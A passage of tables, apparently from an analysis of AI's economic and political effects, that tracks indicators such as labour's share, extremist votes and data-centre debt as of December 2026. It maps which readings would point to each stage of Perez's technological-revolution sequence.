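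| Labour's share | Falling one point a year, with real pay also falling | 49.6%, a record low | Watch |
| Extremist vote | A tenth of the national vote, gained partly over AI | High in some countries for other reasons | Off for AI |
| Party ownership of AI | An extremist party makes a specific promise to the losers | Radical right mostly favours AI | Off |
| Political violence | Repeated attacks by an organized group | About half a dozen separate incidents | Watch |
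| Laws and payments | Losses grow while benefits replace about an eighth of lost pay | Bills only, benefits unchanged | Gap already open |

The next table shows which readings would have to occur together at each stage. The last row describes a path that Perez's sequence leaves out.

| Stage | Combination that would point to it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late installation period | AI borrowing and share prices rising together, few layoffs | Borrowing still rising, shares well below their peak |
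| Turning point, with losses mainly for shareholders, as in 2000 | AI shares down by more than half, few defaults, bank shares steady | Not reached |
| Turning point, with a systemic financial crisis, as in 2008 | Defaults on data-centre debt, a jump in interest on risky debt, bank shares down more than 30% | No sign |
| Extremist politics | A banking crisis or concentrated job losses, and an extremist party that wins votes by promising relief or blaming a group | Grievances present, no such party |
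| Institutional settlement | A funded and enforced law, payments that reach the losers, and support from more than one major party | Proposals only |
| Disruption without a crash | Falling employment among experienced workers, labour's share down a point a year, calm credit markets | Possible early signs among young Americans |
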